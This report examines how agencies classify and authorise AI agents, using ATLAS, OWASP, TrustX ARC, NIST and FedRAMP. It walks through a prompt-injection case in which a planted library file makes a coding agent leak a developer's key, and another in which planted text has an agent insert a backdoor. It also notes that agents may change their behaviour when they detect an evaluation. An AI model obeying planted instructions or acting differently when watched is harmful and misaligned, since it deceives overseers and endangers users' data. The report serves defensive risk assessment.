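ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. It sorts attackers' actions by tactic and technique. A tactic is an aim, such as stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. A security team can describe an incident as a chain of techniques and ask where it could have stopped the attack. MITRE CTID (2026), a MITRE research centre, did this for incidents involving the open-source agent OpenClaw, looking for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on.

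ATLAS also records how much evidence there is for each technique, using three levels defined in MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). A technique is "feasible" if researchers have made it work in an academic setting, "demonstrated" if testers have used it on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. An agency with a limited budget could start with the realized techniques, though attackers may already be using others that nobody has reported.

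The MITRE ATLAS catalogue changes quickly. It grew from 66 techniques in October 2025 to 84 in November, and version 5.4.0 added more techniques for agents in February 2026, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Cunningham (2026) described a further expansion in May. Agencies should therefore note which version an assessment used.

The Five Eyes agencies recommend both OWASP and ATLAS for planning defences, but warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 language-model list may miss attacks specific to agents. The warning was already partly out of date when they published it, because OWASP's agent list had been out for five months and MITRE had been adding agent techniques to ATLAS since October, with help from the security company Zenity.

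### Tiers based on what an agent can do

TrustX ARC, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, rates an agent before any incident occurs. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how closely people supervise it, which systems it can reach, how sensitive its data is and whether anyone can undo its actions. The scores place the agent in one of three tiers, with stricter safeguards at each higher tier. Unlike capability evaluations, which measure a model's skill, ARC assesses what the owner has allowed the agent to do.

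A single 3 puts an agent in the top tier, however low its other scores. In effect:

tier = highest of the twelve scores

An agent also goes in the top tier if people can only watch its actions, not approve or stop them. Liu and colleagues also put any agent with an average score of 1.5 or more in at least the middle tier. This rule never moves an agent up, because an agent with that average must have scored 2 or more on something, which already puts it in at least the middle tier.

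Liu and colleagues argue that no number of safe features should offset one dangerous feature. That is sensible, but it crowds agents into the tiers above the bottom one. An agent must score 1 on every feature to reach the bottom tier, and none of the seven example agents does. Even a tool that only suggests the next line of code lands in the middle tier, because it remembers the session and sees internal code, although the framework elsewhere lists the bottom tier as the expected result for such a tool.

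At a tax agency, nearly every useful agent would handle regulated data and so score a 3. The agency would need to look at the individual scores to see that an agent sending payments needs more attention than one looking up records.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, suggests a simpler basis for tiers. It told its examiners they may classify AI by how serious a failure would be, how much decision-making the bank hands to the AI and how closely people oversee it, but not by how advanced the technology is (OCC, 2026). A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts text.

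Labels from different schemes aren't interchangeable. In ARC, a "level 3" agent leads the work but consults its user, and is rated medium risk. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) uses "level 3" for an agent that plans and acts with little oversight, and rates it high risk. A supplier's promise of "nothing above level 3" is therefore unclear unless the contract names the scale.

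### One leaked key in five schemes

The benefits agency's contractor used a coding agent that read a planted file in a free software library and sent a developer's key to an attacker. Suppose the agent ran under the developer's account, didn't ask permission for each step, and could contact any website.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Where the leak belongs | What an assessor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
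| Five Eyes | Source of the risk | All five categories | Which fault to fix first |
| Cyber AI Profile | The part AI plays | Securing AI, and also resisting AI-enabled attack if the attacker used AI | How the file took control of the agent |
| OWASP's agent list | Type of vulnerability | Goal hijack, tool misuse, privilege abuse and supply chain | How much damage the stolen key could do |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's technique | Prompt injection, then theft through the agent's tools | The same leak happening by accident |
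| TrustX ARC | What the agent can do | Top tier, before the leak happens | Which attack to expect |

The leak fits all five of the Five Eyes categories because each describes a different part of it. The agent could read a key it didn't need (privilege), and nobody had isolated the agent from the rest of the laptop (design). It followed instructions in a stranger's text (behaviour), which arrived in an outside component (structure). The logs would show that the developer's account sent the key (accountability). Each category suggests a different fix, so the categories are more useful as questions to ask about an incident than as a way to sort incidents.

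Most of the schemes link risk to access in some form. An agent that couldn't read the key would have avoided the Five Eyes' privilege risk and OWASP's privilege abuse, and might have scored lower in ARC. ATLAS describes the attack in the most detail, which helps teams detect similar attacks.

The schemes fit some other cases badly. According to Claw Times, OWASP classified the theft of Mexican government data, which attackers carried out with Claude's help, under excessive agency, disclosure of sensitive information and tool misuse. But the attackers were running Claude, so limiting the Mexican agencies' own agents wouldn't have helped. NIST's "thwart" area fits this case better.

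The agents that probed the US Education Department's website are harder still to categorize. The department didn't run them, and no attacker seems to have directed them. OWASP's "rogue agents" category would suit the company that ran them but gives the website's owner little to act on. The term also varies in meaning. The Five Eyes agencies use it for agents that an attacker has compromised, while NIST, NSA and CISA exclude actions directed by an attacker from their definition of a control incident. Two agencies reporting "rogue agents" could therefore be describing different kinds of events.

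ATLAS doesn't cover flaws that a coding tool writes by accident, because they involve no attacker. ARC's extension for coding assistants does list insecure code, along with invented packages and leaked secrets. It doesn't yet cover procurement risks, such as a supplier withdrawing its model, though Liu and colleagues plan to add them.

### Whether AI needs a framework of its own

The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks. They argue that AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, so they face many of the same threats. Real attacks mostly support this. The Amazon Q attacker used a token with too much access, and a team that studied only prompt injection might never have checked the token. CISA's view that AI tools don't change attackers' techniques also supports this approach. The OCC likewise tells examiners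 not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

Experts at a multi-day meeting held by GAO named outdated frameworks and the pace of change in AI as obstacles to governing and trusting AI. They were discussing the problems defenders have when using AI security tools, so their criticism may not apply to every framework for securing AI. Lazer and colleagues say that most current controls are designed for systems that run briefly, do a narrow job or keep a person involved, while agents keep memories, work with other agents and make decisions with less supervision.

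The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Five Eyes agencies accept that rules designed for people don't always work for agents, and that checking components one by one isn't enough. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method in which the assessor starts with a loss, such as paying a thief, and works out which commands could cause it and under what conditions. In the procurement fraud, the assessor would ask what happens if the agent changes a bank account just before paying, even if every component works as designed.

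Several of GAO's experts also complained about fragmented regulation, which a separate set of AI rules could make worse. An agency would do better to keep one security process and add new questions to it. In a normal access review, reviewers ask who has an account and whether each person still needs it. For an AI agent, they should also ask whose text the agent reads and what it can make other agents do.

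This approach is slow. NIST's attempt to fit AI into its existing framework, the Cyber AI Profile, is still a preliminary draft after a year, while MITRE added 18 techniques to ATLAS in about a month. Until NIST finishes the profile, agencies can use OWASP and ATLAS to decide what to ask, and answer those questions within their existing security reviews.

### Whether assessors agree with one another

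It isn't clear whether anyone has tested if two assessors using the same scheme would reach the same judgement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ARC's scoring is subjective and that users may interpret it differently, but they report no trial in which several people scored the same agent.

One of the paper's examples shows how assessors' scores could diverge. The paper describes transaction agents as systems that carry out purchases and payments, and its rubric assigns a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. Yet the example transaction agent gets a 1 for authority, the score for agents that only read or advise, and ends up in the middle tier. Another assessor could reasonably give it a 3, which would move it to the top tier.

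ARC sets an agent's tier by its highest score, which makes such disagreements more important. Suppose an agent deserves a 2 on all twelve dimensions, and an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each, independently of the others. The chance of at least one wrong 3 is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%, so nearly half of such assessments would put the agent in the wrong tier.

A high rate of agreement could also be misleading. If two assessors each put 80% of agents in the top tier and 20% in the middle, they would agree 68% of the time even if they assigned the tiers at random (0.8² + 0.2²). An agency could run its own test by having two people separately score the same 20 agents. Comparing their scores on each question, as well as the tiers, would show which questions people read differently, and the agency could rewrite those before relying on the results.

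## How a government decides whether an AI system may operate

In US federal agencies, a senior official decides whether each system may run by granting or refusing an authorisation to operate. Suppose a benefits agency wants its developers to use a hosted coding agent, whose model runs on a supplier's computers. The agent could edit the source code of the system that pays claimants. The official has to decide whether the time the agent saves is worth the risk to those payments.

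### The US process in order

The agency starts by rating how much harm a failure would cause. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, it rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. Low means a limited adverse effect, moderate a serious one, and high a severe or catastrophic one. The highest of the three becomes the rating for the whole system:

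system rating = highest of (confidentiality, integrity, availability)

A leak of claimants' bank details would be serious, so the agency rates confidentiality as moderate. It gives availability the same rating because staff could repeat last month's payments during a short outage. But an attacker who altered the payment records could steal many millions of dollars, so the agency rates integrity, and therefore the system as a whole, as high.

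The agency then chooses controls from SP 800-53, NIST's standard catalogue. NIST publishes a starting set, called a baseline, for each of the three ratings. Control CA-6 requires a senior official to authorise a system before it starts operating, and CSF Tools' *CA-6* lists it in all three baselines. Agencies tailor the baseline to their own threats, as NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* explains. They can leave out a control that doesn't apply, add others, or replace one safeguard with another. A system can also rely on controls that others run, such as the locks on a shared data centre.

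Once staff have put the controls in place, an assessor checks that they work as intended and, as NIST puts it, are "producing the desired results". To test least privilege, for instance, the assessor might use the agent's account to try to open a claimant's record. The agency writes a plan with deadlines for fixing any remaining problems.

The official receives that plan along with the security and privacy plans, the assessor's reports and a summary, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody else in the agency can accept that risk on the official's behalf. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, gives this job to its chief information officer. The official can reject the system or approve it with conditions and an end date. A successor has to review the decision and sign again.

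After approval, staff keep checking the controls. If this monitoring is good enough, the official can drop the approval's end date and review the risk at regular intervals instead, which NIST calls ongoing authorisation. A change that is likely to affect security or privacy can trigger a new decision. NIST's examples include an upgraded application and new information about a threat.

### What FedRAMP approves

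The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which lets agencies share one review of a cloud service instead of each examining it from scratch. An agency can reuse the evidence from that review, but its own official still has to accept the risk of using the service in that agency.

Cloud suppliers used to need an agency sponsor before they could enter the FedRAMP process. A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, removes that requirement for AI services, according to GSA's *AI in Action* (2025). In August 2025 a council of federal chief information officers asked FedRAMP to prioritise conversational AI for everyday work, GSA (2025) reported. FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* shows that Google's product received a low-level certification in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced a moderate-level authorisation for ChatGPT Enterprise and its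 API in April 2026.

Neither of those approvals is enough for a system with a high rating. But the same family of models can have different approval levels in different products, so the agency has to check the exact product, not just the model's name. Precision Federal's *FedRAMP 20x*, a contractor's guide, lists Claude models on Amazon's government cloud and Gemini models on another Google service as having high-level approval.

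FedRAMP's review covers the supplier's service, including how the supplier protects customers' data. It can't cover what the benefits agency later lets the agent do, or what text from outsiders the agent will read. A certificate can save the agency months of work assessing the servers, but the agency still has to assess how it has set up the agent.

### National security systems and extra rules for AI

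National security systems follow rules from a separate body, the Committee on National Security Systems. These rules use each of the three harm ratings separately instead of applying the highest to everything. If they covered the benefits system, it would need the strictest controls for integrity but not necessarily for confidentiality.

The Defense Department also has its own levels for cloud services. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified work, and level 6 covers secret material. Precision Federal says that new model versions reach Amazon's government cloud weeks to months after their commercial release. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy called for the latest models within 30 days of public release. Faster delivery could improve security, since newer models tend to resist prompt injection better, but it leaves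 testers less time to check whether a particular model does.

The White House budget office, OMB, added rules for "high-impact" AI in an April 2025 memorandum, which doesn't apply to national security systems. Agencies had to test such AI and assess its likely effects before using it. They then had to monitor it, train its operators, keep it under human oversight and offer those affected a way to appeal. These rules clearly suit a model that decides benefit claims. They may not cover a coding agent, because a person reviews its code, even though one flaw in that code could affect every claim.

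Australia's process is much like the American one. Under its Information Security Manual, agencies choose, implement and assess controls, and an official authorises the system before monitoring begins. The main difference is in cloud services. The Australian Signals Directorate closed its central list of certified services in 2020, so each agency now reads independent assessors' reports and makes its own decision. This gives agencies more work, but their officials can't mistake a central certificate for approval of their own set-up.

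### NIST's control overlays for AI

SP 800-53 applies to all kinds of systems, so it doesn't explain how to protect an AI agent. NIST is writing overlays that adapt its controls to particular technologies or uses. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* lists five planned uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The single-agent overlay should cover coding assistants, according to DHInsights, a health technology publication.

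*Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) describes how NIST builds an overlay. Staff pick a use of AI, assess its risks, select existing controls that would reduce them, and adapt those controls to that use. An organisation can then compare the overlay with the controls it already has. For example, it might find that it already restricts who can change files, which helps protect against a poisoned model, but cannot check whether anyone has altered the model.

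The most detailed text so far is an outline that NIST (2026) released in January. It covers only predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when machines will break down, but two of its proposed changes would also make sense for agents.

The outline extends the explanation of AC-6, the control on least privilege, to models and agents. It suggests giving each automated part of the system its own identity, so that a program that trains a model would no longer share an account with the program that runs it.

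RA-5 requires organisations to scan for vulnerabilities but lets them choose how often. Under the outline, they would scan when they deploy the system, after any significant change to the model or the software around it, and at intervals that depend on the risk. An agency that now scans every quarter would also have to scan when its supplier replaces the model.

RA-5 is the only one of the 11 controls in the outline for which NIST proposes more than new explanatory text. Explanatory text helps a careful engineer, but an assessor may have trouble failing a system for ignoring it. NIST also says that organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them.

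NIST planned to publish the first draft overlay by the end of June 2026, but on 20 October its project page still had only the outline and a 2025 concept paper. The agent overlay is last in the planned order, and NIST hopes to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources. The benefits agency therefore has to make its decision without an overlay for agents. The overlays also start from the moderate baseline, so an agency with a high-rated system would have to add more controls.

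### Rating a coding agent for the benefits system

NIST's guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, rates risk on five levels, from very low to very high. For an attack, the assessor rates how likely someone is to try it and how likely the attempt is to cause harm. For an accident, the first rating depends on how often it happens. A lookup table combines the two ratings into an overall likelihood, and a second table combines that likelihood with the impact to give the risk. If the impact is high, for instance, a high likelihood gives high risk, a moderate likelihood gives moderate risk, and a low likelihood gives low risk.

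The benefits agency considers three threats. Planted text could hijack the agent and make it add a backdoor to the payment code. The agent could write a vulnerability by accident. Or the model could suddenly become unavailable. The ratings rest on these assumptions, all of them invented for the example:

- Every rating covers one year, and the hosted service has FedRAMP approval at the high level.
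- Under the original proposal, the agent uses a developer's account on a laptop that holds keys to the live system. It can open any website, and one colleague reviews its changes.
- The agent proposes 2,000 changes a year, and 2% of them contain a flaw that someone could exploit. The single reviewer catches half of these flaws.
- With added controls, the agent works in a closed-off environment without those keys. It can reach only its model and an internal store of approved packages, and it can't accept its own changes.
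- Two people then review each change and run security tests, which together catch 90% of accidental flaws and nearly all deliberate backdoors. The database also limits each employee to claims from their own region.
- The model becomes unavailable between one and ten times a year. Developers can write code by hand when this happens, and the added controls include a tested replacement.
- The official won't accept any high risk, and will accept a moderate one only with conditions and an end date.

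Attackers are highly likely to try to hijack the agent, because they already leave instructions for coding agents on public websites. Under the original proposal, an attempt would probably do harm, because the agent could reach live keys. The added controls don't stop attackers from trying, but they make success unlikely. The impact is high in both cases, because a backdoor that reaches the payment system does the same damage however it got there.

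The agent writes 40 accidental flaws a year (2,000 × 2%), of which 20 reach the live system under the proposal and four with the controls. NIST's scale rates 20 accidents a year as high (10 to 100) and four as moderate (one to ten). The agency assumes that these flaws would expose some claimants' records, which would be serious but not catastrophic. The limits in the database make any one flaw less likely to do so.

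| Threat | Set-up | Attempt or accident | Harm if it happens | Overall likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack adds a backdoor | Proposed | High | High | High | High | High |
| | With controls | High | Low | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Accidental vulnerability | Proposed | High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| | With controls | Moderate | Low | Low | Moderate | Low |
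| Model unavailable | Proposed | Moderate | High | Moderate | Low | Low |
| | With controls | Moderate | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The official has to refuse the original proposal because of the hijack risk. The controlled version is acceptable under the agency's rule, but the moderate rating depends on two busy reviewers noticing a backdoor that an attacker has tried to hide, and nobody has tested whether they can.

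The official therefore approves the controlled version for six months, in stages. For the first two months the agent may read the code and report flaws but not change anything. After that it may propose changes to separate projects that handle neither payments nor personal records. This stays close to the Five Eyes agencies' cautious advice.

Before the agent is allowed to work on payment code, a red team (people who attack a system with its owner's permission) will insert 30 backdoors into proposed changes. If the reviewers miss any, the agent will not be allowed to work on that code. Catching all 30 would still leave some doubt, because reviewers who miss 10% of backdoors on average would do so about 4% of the time (0.9^30).

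### How much the ratings can bear

On NIST's 100-point scale, low runs from 5 to 20 and moderate from 21 to 79, so the same label can cover large differences. If the reviewers were much worse than the agency assumed, the chance of harm from a hijack could rise from low to moderate, but the final risk would still be moderate. The official would see the same rating whether a backdoor rarely or often got past the reviewers. This is a good reason to set a specific test for the reviewers instead of relying on the rating.

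The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* objects that the likelihood levels mean different things in different tables. The institute promotes a rival method, but the benefits example supports its objection. If the scores were percentages, an 80% to 95% chance of an attempt and a 5% to 20% chance that the attempt causes harm would give a 4% to 19% chance of harm overall. That is low on NIST's scale, but the lookup table rates the combination moderate.

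NIST answers that these are scores based on evidence and judgement, not statistical probabilities. Where the lookup table's results differ from multiplication, they also tend to be on the cautious side. That makes the table tolerable for deciding whether to require more controls. It is less useful for comparing costs, because an agency can't tell from two moderate ratings which risk would be cheaper to reduce.

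An agency has no data on how often problems occur with a tool it hasn't used, but it can collect some by giving the tool access in stages. If the true rate of flawed changes is 2%, the first 1,000 proposed changes will usually include between 11 and 29 flawed ones. Finding 60 would show that the 2% assumption was badly wrong, provided that the tests can detect the flaws. Deliberate attacks are harder to count, because six months without a reported attack could mean that there were none or that nobody noticed them. The agency can at least vary each of its assumptions about attacks in turn and check whether its decision would change.

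### Approving something that keeps changing

The supplier may replace the model the week after the official approves the system. A new model seems to meet NIST's definition of a significant change, but smaller changes can matter too. In its outline for predictive AI, NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, and proposes expanding the impact analysis control, CM-4, to cover them. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July was one such change.

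The agency could require the supplier to keep one version available and give notice before changing it, but refusing updates for long could leave the agency with a model that is more vulnerable to newer attacks. It would be better for the agency to run its own security tests on each new version and switch only if that version passes. NIST advises agencies to recheck only the controls that a change affects and to reuse earlier results for the rest. For a new model, the agency would have to test again whether planted text can hijack the agent, but it wouldn't have to reinspect the data centre's locks.

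Even an unchanged model can behave differently from one day to the next because, as GAO notes, generative AI may produce different outputs from identical inputs. An assessor who checks a firewall rule once can expect the same result tomorrow, but an agent that does something dangerous in 1% of runs will pass a single test 99% of the time. The assessor would need 299 clean runs to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, and only for the situation tested. An agent with a 1% rate would pass all 299 runs just under 5% of the time.

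More test runs may not be enough if the agent can detect that it is being tested. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Monitoring during real work helps because the agent is less likely to treat the situation as a test. Staff could record blocked connections, refused commands and the share of changes that fail security tests, and pause the agent if any of these measures rises sharply.

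Controls outside the model are easier to check than the model's behaviour. An official can check whether the environment contains a key to the live system, and the answer doesn't depend on how the agent behaves that day. The official should therefore give more weight to the agent's lack of a permission than to a good score on a behavioural test.

The supplier may have tested a different system from the one the agency will use. For example, it might have tested the model with its filters on and no access to outside packages, while the agency adds tools, old code and custom instructions. CAISSI's evaluations could check suppliers' claims, but the centre can't test every agency's configuration.

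The agency's red team should therefore attack the AI agent as developers will use it, and write new attacks each time, because repeating last year's attacks would mostly show whether the supplier had blocked those. The team could test again every three months and after each change of model. This is expensive, and a small agency might need to share a team with others. An agency that can't afford repeated testing probably shouldn't let the AI agent change important software.

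### How well agencies carry out the process

Audits of ordinary systems suggest that agencies often fail to meet security requirements. In December 2019 GAO reported that 15 of 24 large agencies didn't always use FedRAMP to authorise cloud services. One agency used 90 services that had not gone through the programme. GAO also found required information missing from the paperwork of agencies it examined more closely. For the 2020 fiscal year, inspectors general judged the security programmes of only 7 of 23 large civilian agencies effective.

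Those findings predate AI agents, and agencies may have improved since then. The closest recent evidence on AI comes from Brookings, which found that most inventory entries for deployed high-impact uses were missing risk information. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether an agency ran its tests.

No public audit seems to have examined how agencies authorise AI agents. GAO based its November 2026 assessment on published research, agency documents, interviews and a meeting of experts, and did not set out to inspect individual approvals. An auditor could take a sample of approved agents and compare the model version and permissions in each authorisation with those now in use. The auditor could then test whether each agent can take one action that its authorisation rules out.
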